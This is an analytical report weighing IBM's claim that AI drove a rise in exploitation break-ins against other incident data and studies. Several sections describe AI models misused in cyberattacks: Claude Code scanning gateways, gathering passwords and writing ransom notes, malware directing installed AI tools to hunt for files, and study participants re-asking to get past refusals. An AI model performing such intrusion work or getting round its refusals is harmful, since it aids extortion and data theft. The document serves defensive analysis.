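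A repair helps more if attackers would have found the same flaw. OpenSSH's developers say that other researchers independently found several bugs that had already been found with AI, and they now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. If such overlap is common, each repair removes a flaw that attackers might soon have used, and the 4,458 unrepaired reports are more worrying because someone else may find the same flaws.

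Publishing a repair can also help attackers find the flaws it fixes. Suppose the maker of the furniture company's file-transfer software uses AI to find 20 flaws and fixes them all in one update. Attackers might have found only one of the 20 by themselves that year, but now they can compare the old and new versions, perhaps with AI, and learn about all of them. A customer who installs the update the same day is safer than before, but one who takes 38 days, the average for Synack's customers, may be in more danger during that time than if nobody had looked for the flaws.

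Faster discovery therefore probably helps people whose software updates itself, such as most users of a web browser, and hurts organisations that install updates late. Many public-facing applications are updated late because a firm has to test the update or take the server offline. AI could narrow this gap by helping to write and test repairs. So far, though, figures from Anthropic's programme suggest that repairs are speeding up more slowly than discovery.

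Some systems will never get a fix. Copeland, which sells the supermarket refrigeration controllers that attackers tried to exploit within two hours, stopped issuing patches for them in March 2026. Clubic advises shops to take the controllers off the open internet and plan to replace them.

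## Whether AI lets less skilled attackers succeed

In 2025 AI helped some criminals with little skill write malware, but in the largest controlled study from that period, novices with AI chatbots still failed nearly all the harder attacks. By April 2026 an AI agent could complete the same attacks with very little human help. IBM's evidence for a lower barrier to entry is a jump in the number of ransomware groups. This evidence is weak because the number also rises when existing groups split up or change names.

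### What IBM claims

In the index's executive summary, IBM mainly predicts that AI will help less skilled attackers, while in the Canadian release it states that AI already does. The prediction also implies that some change has already happened, since IBM writes that the barrier to entry "will shrink further". In the main press release, IBM describes "collapsing barriers to entry" in ransomware and gives three reasons: criminals reuse leaked tools, follow established methods and increasingly use AI to automate their work. This version of the claim is the easiest to defend because AI is only one of the reasons.

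A lower barrier could mean that AI lets novices carry out attacks they couldn't before, or that more people attempt attacks. IBM's evidence also includes competent attackers working faster, which doesn't require a lower barrier. These changes affect the number of break-ins differently. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 competent attackers each make 10 attempts a year and succeed 5% of the time, which gives 50 break-ins a year.

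| Change | Break-ins a year |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| The competent attackers make 14 attempts each instead of 10 | 70 |
| 50 novices join, make 10 attempts each and succeed 1% of the time | 55 |
| The same novices succeed 5% of the time, thanks to AI | 75 |

IBM's 44% rise is most likely a rise in successful break-ins, so even a large number of novices would hardly affect it if most of their attacks failed. Professionals working faster could produce a similar rise without any newcomers.

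### The number of ransomware groups

Ransomware groups lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. IBM counted 49% more of these groups in 2025, up from 73 to 109, but the number of publicly named victims rose by only about 12%. The average number of named victims per group therefore fell by about a quarter (1.12 ÷ 1.49 = 0.75). The ten largest groups also became less dominant. IBM takes this as a sign of lower barriers to entry, with more small groups of varying skill.

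Novices joining could produce many small groups, but so could large gangs breaking up. Suppose a gang with 60 victims a year splits into three groups with 20 victims each. The number of groups triples and the victims per group fall by two thirds, even though no new attackers have joined.

In large ransomware gangs, a core team often writes the software and rents it to "affiliates", who carry out the break-ins and pay the core team a share of the ransom. The Record reported that American and European police have destroyed the infrastructure of several large gangs, including LockBit and BlackCat, but have struggled to arrest the people behind them. Many of those people start new gangs. The security company Flashpoint found that many new groups are old ones under another name, and that some use leaked ransomware code. SafePay, for example, shares code with LockBit. Leaked code makes it easier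 for newcomers to get started, even without AI.

The Record also cites an estimate that about 50 groups appeared and 30 disappeared in each of three years. At that rate, IBM's count would have risen from 73 groups to 93 in a year, or 27%, even if new groups were forming no faster than before. It actually rose by 36 groups rather than 20. The comparison is rough because each company that tracks ransomware defines a group in its own way.

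Other trackers agree with IBM that the number of groups rose, but not that each group had fewer victims. *2025 Shattered Records* (2026), by the American company GuidePoint Security, counted 7,515 publicly named victims in 2025, far more than in 2024.

| | IBM | GuidePoint Security |
|---|---|---|
| Groups in 2025 | 109 | 124 |
| Rise in the number of groups | 49% | 46% |
| Rise in publicly named victims | about 12% | 58% |
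| Change in victims per group | −25% | +8% |

Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2025), from another security company, falls in between. It reports an average of 535 victims a month in the third quarter of 2025, up 27% from 420 in the middle of 2024. All these counts rely on what the criminals publish on their websites, and a gang may exaggerate or may never list a victim who pays quickly.

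The timing doesn't clearly point to AI either. AI models improved throughout 2024, 2025 and early 2026, but the number of active ransomware groups rose and fell. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) counted 51 in the first quarter of 2024, a peak of 85 in the third quarter of 2025, and 71 in the first quarter of 2026. Between those last two quarters, the ten largest groups' share of named victims rose from 57% to 71%. Most of the newcomers named fewer than ten victims. The number of groups rose to a new high of 93 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026). Police raids and quarrels between criminals explain such swings better than a steady improvement in AI, though AI could still have contributed to the longer upward trend.

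An experienced affiliate of the Qilin gang founded The Gentlemen, one of the most successful new groups, after leaving Qilin over an unpaid commission of about $48,000. The new group had no victims in August 2025 and 166 in the first quarter of 2026. It had a stock of about 14,700 firewalls that its operators had already broken into, mainly through one known flaw that let them bypass the login. Although its founder was experienced, The Gentlemen would count in IBM's figures as one more group, and its break-ins through those firewalls as exploitation of a public-facing application.

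Some new groups seem to lack skill. A bug in the ransomware used by a small group called Obscura makes any file larger than one gigabyte unrecoverable, even if the victim pays. The bug also hurts the group, because people are less likely to pay a gang that can't restore their files.

GuidePoint Security also found that the gangs' use of AI "remains rudimentary among less mature threat actors". More experienced criminals were putting more effort into finding uses for it. If AI were the main reason for the many new groups, the newcomers would probably rely on it most.

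### Criminals who relied on AI

Individual cases are better evidence than the number of gangs, because investigators can sometimes see what the attacker asked an AI model to do. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes several people of widely varying skill who misused Claude.

The clearest example of a low-skilled criminal is a UK-based ransomware seller, active on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The seller offered ransomware for $400, a fuller kit for $800 and a tool for hiding malware from security software for $1,200. Anthropic concluded that the seller apparently couldn't write the encryption or fix faults without Claude. The software was still capable, and included methods for avoiding detection. This is close to a novice doing something that novices couldn't do before. But the product was for use after a break-in, so buyers still needed a way into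 their victims' systems. Anthropic doesn't report how many people bought the kits or whether anyone used them successfully.

In another case, a single criminal used Claude Code to steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations in about a month. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access gateways, helped to collect passwords, analysed the stolen files and wrote ransom notes. Some of the demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic also presents this case as a sign that AI is lowering the barriers to cybercrime. But it calls the operation sophisticated, and the criminal had given Claude Code a detailed file of preferred attack methods, so this looks more like a competent attacker doing the work of a team.

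Anthropic's report also describes the North Korean IT workers mentioned in IBM's press release. They seemed unable to write basic code or professional emails without Claude, yet they held jobs at large companies. North Korea used to train such workers for years, so AI may have removed a bottleneck, though not one in breaking into servers.

The case most similar to the attacks behind IBM's 44% rise involved skilled attackers. A group that Anthropic considers Chinese used Claude over nine months against targets in Vietnam, and its work included tools for attacking WordPress websites and for testing file-upload pages like the furniture maker's. Its members already knew Windows, Linux, web applications and databases well.

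Anthropic can see what people ask Claude, but not what they could have done without it. A person who asks for help with every step may be unable to do the work, or may just be saving time. Anthropic's judgements about skill are therefore informed guesses. Anthropic also sells Claude, the product whose power it is describing.

Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking person or small group who broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Amazon rated their skill as low to medium. It could read their attack plans, stolen data and program code because they had left these on a server that anyone could reach.

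The attackers used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write programs. Their scripts searched the internet for firewall login pages and tried common passwords. They succeeded where the owner had left the administration page open to the internet, chosen a weak password and not required a second proof of identity, and they didn't exploit any flaw in the firewalls. In several organisations they then copied the full database of employees' login details. They also targeted backup servers, which often precedes a ransomware attack.

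The attackers' notes record many failures. When they tried to exploit software flaws inside victims' networks, they often found that the owner had patched the program or closed the connection they needed. AI gave them technically correct commands, but they couldn't troubleshoot commands that failed or adapt exploits to an unusual system. They described one victim's main systems as "well-protected" and usually moved on to easier targets.

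Amazon concludes that this scale would once have required a larger and more skilled team. That is plausible for the number and variety of programs the attackers wrote, but less so for the break-ins, since criminals had scripts for guessing passwords long before AI. The Gentlemen's stock of firewalls was more than 20 times as large. The case supports IBM's claim that AI lowers the barrier for attackers, but not its explanation of the 44% rise. The break-ins happened in 2026, after the rise, and an investigator would probably record them under valid accounts rather than internet-facing applications.

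*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score based on the user's apparent threat, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or possible harm. The share with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. More people with low or moderate skill were using Claude during live attacks instead of only to prepare for them.

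Most users still stuck to preparation. About two thirds used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Technical skill was also a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, so it accounted for only about 8% of the variation there (0.28² = 0.08).

The risk score doesn't measure whether an attack worked. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Their data make it likely that unskilled people were attempting more with AI by early 2026, but it is unknown how many of them broke into a system.

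### Tests with and without AI

A controlled study can show what people would have managed without AI. The largest is *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which the UK AI Security Institute commissioned from the American research institute RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of different skill levels attempted three simulated multi-step attacks. The researchers randomly gave half of them access to leading AI models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

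AI increased novices' completion rate on the easiest attack by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for people with a technical background. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

These differences were mostly too small to be statistically significant. For example, if 40 novices had AI and 40 didn't, and about 30% of them finished the easiest attack, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 10 points (√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 40) = 0.10), so an increase of 18 points would have a 95% range from about −2 to +38 points. AI may therefore have made no difference to novices or helped them a great deal. The failures on the harder attacks are more informative, because they show that chatbots hadn't turned ordinary people into capable attackers.

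Among people who finished an attack, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical users were 1.4 times faster. Those figures weren't statistically significant either, and the people who finished may have been the more able ones in each group.

AI helped novices most with the first few steps. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them basic knowledge or the motivation to keep going. Schachner and Wachter (2026) report something similar in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, based on one student who was new to hacking. But she was also one of the two researchers and had worked with computer systems for about six years. If AI mainly helps people get started, it could increase the number of would-be attackers more than the number of successful ones.

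Refusals also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least one request, and 40% of those participants had to ask at least three more times. A determined criminal might be better at getting around refusals than a volunteer in a study.

Researchers at IBM and the American university William & Mary observed 41 participants, all with access to an AI assistant, in a 24-hour hacking contest with 17 new challenges (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*). Of the participants with neither security nor AI expertise, 85% solved one challenge or none. Of those with little security expertise but a lot of AI expertise, 64% achieved a middling or high score.

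This seems to be only weak evidence that skill with AI can replace knowledge of security. Tang and colleagues measured AI expertise by the number of security challenges a person had already solved with AI, so an "AI expert" had practised this very kind of task. The percentages may also come from very few people (7 out of 11 would give 64%), and the study had no comparison group without AI.

The chat records are more useful than the scores. Many novices pasted in a whole challenge and told the assistant to solve it. When that failed, some pasted it in again, which worked less often than their other approaches. People with more expertise told the assistant what they had noticed and what errors they had seen. One participant with no security experience did well by asking the assistant to explain things, and later said the main difficulty was not knowing what to ask. The attackers Amazon described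 had much the same problem when their commands failed.

A larger contest, run by the training company Hack The Box, produced conflicting reports. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 73% of 120 teams with AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 teams without, and that the advantage was greatest among lower-ranked teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. The two reports may use different measures of skill, since a team's rank depends on how well it did in the contest. Teams also chose whether to use AI, so those with agents may have been keener or better prepared.

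### From chatbots to agents

With a chatbot, a novice has to describe the problem, copy the suggested command, run it and report what happened. An agent does this by itself. Tang and colleagues tested the difference by giving the contest's challenges to several agents that used the same AI models as the human participants' assistant. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, in about four hours and for less than $100. With the weakest model, the same agent scored only 1,100 points, so a good agent still needs a capable model.

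In that contest, the human was often the weak part of the team. RAND's trial with chatbots may therefore understate what a novice could have done with an agent at the time. Criminals were already using agents, and 80% of the banned accounts Guru and colleagues studied had used Claude Code.

RAND then repeated its own challenges with newer models. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, both publicly available in April 2026. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, including those that almost nobody had finished in up to eight hours with a chatbot. Running all the challenges cost less than $20 in total. The researchers gave the agent instructions that contained no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a program got stuck.

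This is the best evidence that AI can let novices do what they couldn't before, although the researchers ran the agent themselves rather than giving it to a new group of novices. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled people can probably exploit many unpatched systems already, or will be able to very soon. Such people used to need someone more skilled to write a program that exploited a known flaw, but an agent can now write and run that program on request.

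The simulated systems were easier targets than those of a well-run company. They contained flaws that the agent could find, and nobody was watching for intruders or trying to stop them. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, but many real systems don't have any. If the furniture maker leaves its file-transfer server unpatched and nobody checks the logs, the server is similar to those in RAND's test.

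## Whether other incident data show the same rise

Three other companies also found that exploitation was the most common way attackers broke in during all or part of 2025, but they disagree about whether it had grown. Verizon found a larger rise than IBM did, Mandiant found a slight fall, and Cisco Talos saw a surge that faded within months. None of them measured how many break-ins involved AI.

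### The figures side by side

The largest collection is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. Verizon, an American telecommunications company, pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including security firms, police forces and insurers. It counts a case as a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised person.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) is closer in kind to IBM's index because it covers break-ins that the company investigated itself. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q4 2025* (2026) also covers the company's own investigations, but Cisco reports quarterly. Red Canary instead monitors clients' computers and accounts for signs of intrusion and counts the threats it detects, according to FIR Risk's *E86* (2026), an article that compares Red Canary's 2026 report with IBM's index.

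| Source | Period | Cases | Unit counted | What counts as exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 2025 | roughly 160 (estimate) | Incident response cases | Use of a weakness in a public-facing application, including a wrong setting |
| Verizon | November 2024 to October 2025 | 20,023 | Confirmed data breaches, without those due to errors or insiders' misuse | Use of a vulnerability |
| Mandiant | 2025 | about 410 (estimate) | Investigations | Use of a flaw that has a CVE number |
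| Cisco Talos | Third and fourth quarters of 2025 | not given | Incident response cases | Use of a weakness in a public-facing application |
| Red Canary | 2025 | more than 110,000 | Confirmed threats on clients' systems | No comparable figure |

The changes below are in exploitation's share of cases. The earlier figure for Mandiant comes from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025* (2025).

| Source | Earlier share | Latest share | Change in points | Change in per cent |
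|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2024 to 2025 | 30% | 40% | +10 | +33% |
| Verizon, previous edition to 2026 edition | 20% | 31% | +11 | +55% |
| Mandiant, 2024 to 2025 | 33% | 32% | −1 | −3% |
| Cisco Talos, third to fourth quarter of 2025 | 62% | about 40% | −22 | −35% |

IBM's row shows 33% rather than 44% because the 44% is probably a rise in the number of cases. Verizon advertises its result as a "55% increase", but that is a rise in the share, so it probably isn't comparable with IBM's 44%.

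Verizon's data therefore show a rise of almost the same size as IBM's in percentage points. Mandiant also ranked exploitation first but found no growth. Exploitation had already ranked first in Mandiant's investigations for five years, while that ranking was new at IBM and Verizon. Cisco's figures can't confirm or rule out a rise from one year to the next, because they compare two quarters of the same year.

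### Why Verizon found a larger rise

Random variation can't explain Verizon's result, because with about 20,000 breaches it moves a share by less than one percentage point. A change in what Verizon collected is a more plausible explanation. For this edition, Verizon added contributors and gathered more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns and ransomware group activity.

Some extortion campaigns depend on a single flaw in one product. In August 2025, for example, criminals broke into companies through Oracle's E-Business Suite, which firms use to run their finances and operations. They demanded money in September under the name CL0P, Mandiant reports. A database that adds many victims of such a campaign at once will show more exploitation.

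If, hypothetically, 2,000 of Verizon's 20,023 breaches came from new bulk collection of this kind and all began with exploitation, removing them would lower exploitation's share from 31% to 23% and eliminate most of the rise. Verizon acknowledges that changes in its contributors influence the data, but it doesn't say how many breaches the new sources supplied, so the real effect could be much smaller.

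The reports also cover different periods, because Verizon's year runs from November to October. Criminals exploited a flaw in Cleo, a file-transfer product, on a large scale in late 2024. Break-ins from November and December 2024 count towards Verizon's latest year but towards the previous year at IBM and Mandiant. The December 2025 attacks on React Server Components fall in IBM's latest year but after the end of Verizon's. A large campaign in November or December can therefore raise the growth rate in one report and lower it in another.

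The companies disagree even more about stolen credentials. IBM's share for valid accounts rose from 30% to 32%, while Verizon's share for credential abuse fell from 22% to 13%. Part of the fall comes from Verizon's new category for pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to win someone's trust, often over the phone. Without this change, credential abuse would have been 16%.

If a caller persuades a company's help desk to reset an employee's password and then logs in with it, Verizon would probably record the attack as pretexting and Mandiant as voice phishing, while an IBM investigator could reasonably choose valid accounts. Verizon's 13% figure for credential abuse covers only breaches in which it was the first known step. Attackers abused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches.

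Combining categories again changes the ranking. Credential abuse, phishing and pretexting together started 35% of the breaches in Verizon's data, slightly more than exploitation's 31%. But the year before, credential abuse and phishing alone started 38%, and exploitation 20%. Exploitation became much more common relative to the other categories, however they are grouped.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) also gives the share of exploitation by industry, which can be used to check some of IBM's least reliable numbers.

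| Industry | Exploitation's share, IBM | Exploitation's share, Verizon | Verizon's breaches in the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 32% | 38% | 2,713 |
| Finance and insurance | 36% | 22% | 1,300 |
| Healthcare | 100% | 20% | 1,438 |

IBM's 100% for healthcare is probably based on seven cases at most. Verizon's much larger collection suggests that hospitals and clinics suffer break-ins of every kind, and that IBM's figure is not a good reason for a healthcare firm to neglect phishing. In manufacturing, where IBM had more cases, the two companies' figures are much closer.

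### Why Mandiant found none

Mandiant reports its workload as more than 500,000 hours and doesn't give a number of cases, but its percentages suggest a total of 412 investigations. That total fits all the shares it published for 17 industry groups and for the 20 attack techniques and sub-techniques it ranked. The smallest industry share, 0.2%, would be a single case. A multiple of 412 would also fit but is unlikely, as with IBM's total.

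That is more than twice IBM's estimated caseload, but still small enough for chance to affect the result. If Mandiant knew the entry route in about 350 cases in each year, the 95% range for the true change runs from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 6. For IBM, with 150 such cases, the range runs from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 21. A rise of a few points would fit both companies' data, so the underlying trend may be the same and the difference between their results due to chance.

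IBM's and Mandiant's results could also differ because they define exploitation differently. Mandiant counts an exploit only if the flaw has a CVE number, so a break-in through a wrong setting would count as exploitation at IBM but not at Mandiant. Mandiant also has a separate category for SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form, such as a search box. MITRE's catalogue would normally put that attack under public-facing applications. If attacks of these kinds grew in 2025, they would raise IBM's figure but not Mandiant's.

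Mandiant has another category, prior compromise, for cases in which one group breaks in and hands its access to another. It accounted for 10% of cases in 2025, up from 8%. In some of these cases, the first group may have broken in with an exploit, so the 2-point rise could hide a little growth in the use of exploits.

Even one company's figures can differ depending on how it treats cases with an unknown entry route. Mandiant's 32% is a share of the investigations in which it could identify the entry route. In its ranking of techniques, exploitation of a public-facing application appears in 27.7% of investigations. That ranking uses MITRE's broader definition, which should make the figure higher. It is most likely lower because the total includes cases whose entry route nobody could establish. Comparing 32% from one year's report with 27.7% from another's would therefore show a false decline.

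The victims' location makes a larger difference. Exploits started 51% of Mandiant's cases in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but 28% in the Americas. A firm that won many European clients could therefore report more exploitation even if attackers' behaviour had not changed. IBM's caseload moved towards North America, which would have lowered the share of its cases that began with exploits if its clients there resemble Mandiant's. Exploits started only 6% of break-ins into cloud systems, where voice phishing was the most common starting point at 23%.

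### A surge within the year

Cisco's quarterly reports show how much one wave of attacks can contribute to a yearly figure. In the third quarter of 2025, 62% of Cisco's cases began with exploitation, according to the Cisco Talos newsletter *I'm locked in*. Cisco Talos connects this peak with ToolShell, a wave of SharePoint attacks that began in July. The share fell to about 40% in the fourth quarter, when attackers were using the Oracle and React flaws.

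Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q1 2026* (2026) found that phishing was again the most common way in, as it had been in the second quarter of 2025. Phishing accounted for more than a third of the cases in which Cisco could determine how the attacker gained access.

X-Force might have seen a similar pattern. Suppose exploitation made up the same share of its cases as of Cisco's in the second half of 2025 (62% in the third quarter and 40% in the fourth), and each quarter had the same number of cases. Exploitation would then need to average only 29% in the first half, about IBM's level for 2024, to reach 40% for the year ((29 + 29 + 62 + 40) ÷ 4 = 40). On these assumptions, the whole increase would come from six months in which attackers exploited a few widely installed products. IBM could test this by publishing quarterly figures.

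Ransomware's share of Cisco's cases also fell, from nearly half in each of the first two quarters to 20% in the third and 13% in the fourth, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Changes that large suggest that a single quarter of Cisco's cases is weak evidence about attackers in general.

Mandiant's data also point to waves. The three flaws it saw most often in 2025 were in Oracle's E-Business Suite, SharePoint and SAP NetWeaver, another program that large companies use to run their business. Mandiant says attackers had used all three as zero-days. It found at least two groups using one of the later SharePoint flaws before Microsoft patched it in July. This conflicts with Eye Security's decision to withdraw its zero-day claim, although the two companies may have seen different attacks.

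Mandiant handled break-ins from all three waves but found no rise, because exploitation had been just as common among its cases in 2024. Whether a firm reports an increase depends on how many of its clients ran the affected products in each year.

### What alerts can show

Responders usually see a break-in after it has done damage, while a monitoring firm like Red Canary can see an attack when it is still a suspicious login or an odd program on one computer. If Red Canary blocked the intruder's program on the furniture maker's upload server within minutes, it would count the event as a confirmed threat. The furniture maker might never need to call investigators, and then the event would be missing from figures like IBM's.

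Red Canary's best-known result is an 850% increase in detections of threats to identities, such as someone else using an employee's account. FIR Risk overstates this result by treating it as confirmation that stolen logins are the main way in. Detections can rise because a company monitors more accounts or improves its detection rules, and a suspicious login may not lead to anything further. The figure also includes accounts that attackers took over after getting in by another route.

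The 850% figure therefore doesn't contradict IBM's finding that exploitation ranked first. Attackers could be trying stolen passwords far more often while most serious break-ins still begin with software flaws. A direct comparison of the two companies' findings would require the number of Red Canary's threats that began with a public-facing application in each year.

### Evidence that repairs became slower

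Verizon also offers evidence on whether defenders had slowed down, which IBM's figures don't measure. It examined scans of more than 13,000 organisations for flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited.

| Flaws on CISA's list | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share that organisations fully repaired | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to a full repair | 32 days | 43 days |
| Number a typical organisation had to repair | 11 | 16 |

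At the 1% daily chance of a break-in used earlier, taking 43 days to repair a flaw instead of 32 raises the total chance from about 27% to 35%. Slower repairs could therefore produce a sizeable rise in break-ins even if attackers got no faster. A typical organisation also had more of these flaws, which gave attackers more openings.

Synack's customers repaired faster in 2025, but Verizon's sample is much broader. On balance, the evidence suggests that repairs slowed for many organisations. Verizon warns that its methods find correlations, not causes, so it can't show that slower repairs caused the rise in exploitation.

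Security staff had many more instances of these flaws to repair during the slowdown. One of Verizon's partners recorded 527 million in 2025, compared with 296 million in 2024, from a similar number of organisations. Staff repaired 64 million of them before CISA had listed the flaw, 30% more than the year before. The total grew faster, so the share they repaired that early fell from 17% to 12%.

Of 991 flaws on CISA's list that attackers had used during the previous year, Verizon found that attackers were using nearly half almost every day. Of those, 80% were old enough to have CVE numbers from before 2024. Attackers didn't need AI to discover these flaws, though they may have used it to find companies that hadn't patched them.

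CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation more to companies falling behind on patching than to AI. IBM's press release gives AI a much larger role.

### What the other firms found about AI

Mandiant comes closest to contradicting IBM on AI. It says attackers increasingly use AI, especially in the early stages of an attack, but it doesn't consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI". It blames human and systemic failures for the vast majority of successful break-ins. This is a judgement by people who investigated the cases, not a count, and it doesn't rule out that AI made some attacks faster.

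Mandiant's examples mostly concern scouting, deception and malware. In one case, attackers tampered with a software package to get a password-stealing program onto the victim's computer. The program checked for installed AI tools and, if it found any, instructed them to search for useful files, so the attackers used AI after they had gained access.

Verizon's numbers describe what attackers asked an AI model to do. It worked with Anthropic on data from 793 accounts that had used Claude for malicious hacking between March 2025 and February 2026. Verizon looked at 837 instances in which people sought help getting into a system. Phishing made up 44% of them and exploitation 32%. The previous section discusses Anthropic's later, longer analysis, which covered 832 accounts.

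Phishing's share of Verizon's breaches stayed at 16%, and email phishing fell from 14% to 6% of Mandiant's cases. Phishing should have grown the most if requests for AI's help translated directly into break-ins. Verizon suggests that AI may help less experienced criminals write better messages without fooling more organisations. AI could still make a bigger difference to exploitation, which depends more on a working program than on good prose. Verizon calls the 32% concerning because exploitation was already growing in its breach data, but it has no data on how many of those requests led to a break-in.

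Most requests involved familiar methods. For the typical request, at least 55 known programs already did what the person wanted, and fewer than 2.5% of requests involved a technique with at most one known program. This supports IBM's view that AI speeds up old methods, but it doesn't measure how much faster attackers became or how many more victims they reached.

Verizon's publicity, like IBM's, blurs the distinction between AI's presence and its effect. Its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), presents the 31% figure with the words "in an AI world", but also notes that the data predate the latest advances in AI models.

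According to FIR Risk, Red Canary found that AI-enhanced attacks "don't fundamentally change how threats present themselves". Defenders' existing alarms should therefore still work, but AI-enhanced attacks are hard to count because an alert looks the same whether or not the attacker used AI.

### IBM's count of AI-enabled breaches

IBM's figure for AI's part in breaches comes from the breach-cost study mentioned earlier, which found that one in four malicious breaches were AI-enabled, up 56%. IBM (2026) announced the results on 29 July 2026, before IBM Japan presented them in August. The Ponemon Institute, an American research organisation, conducted the study, which IBM sponsored and analysed.

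The study covers 602 organisations around the world that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM describes many of the findings as "reported" by the organisations, so they seem to rest largely on victims' own accounts. X-Force's entry-route figures, by contrast, come from its investigators.

IBM does not define "AI-enabled" in the announcement or on the web page for its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026). It names only the main kinds, deepfakes and AI-enabled malware. The term could cover an attack that depended on AI throughout, or one in which a criminal used a chatbot to improve a single program. IBM also counts breaches in the announcement but describes a 56% increase in "AI-driven attacks" on the web page, which could include attacks that failed.

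Victims can report only what they know. An employee who took a call from a fake version of the chief executive may later learn that the voice was artificial. The furniture maker has no similar way to tell whether an attacker used AI to find the missing check on its upload page. A study of victims will therefore tend to find AI used to deceive people and miss AI used to find flaws, which IBM blames for the 44% rise.

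The 56% increase is probably more than luck if the study had enough malicious breaches. With 300 in each year, for example, a rise from 16% to 25% would give a z-score of 2.7, which chance alone would rarely produce. But victims and their investigators had heard more about AI attacks by early 2026. Some of the increase could come from their recognising or suspecting AI in cases they would have attributed to ordinary fraud a year earlier.

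Even an accurate count wouldn't confirm the 44%, because that figure concerns how attackers got in, while the one in four concerns whether they used AI at any stage. In an invented set of 100 malicious breaches, 40 might begin with a public-facing application and 25 might involve AI. The two groups might not overlap at all, if every AI case was a deepfake call or malware that arrived by email, or all 25 AI cases might be among the 40. AI could therefore have played a part in anywhere from none to 63% of the breaches that began with an application, without changing either headline figure.

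The 44% and the 56% can't meaningfully be added, because one breach can belong to both groups. The growth rates also have different bases, since the 56% appears to be a rise in a share of the breaches Ponemon studied rather than in a number of cases. That share could grow even if the total number of breaches fell.
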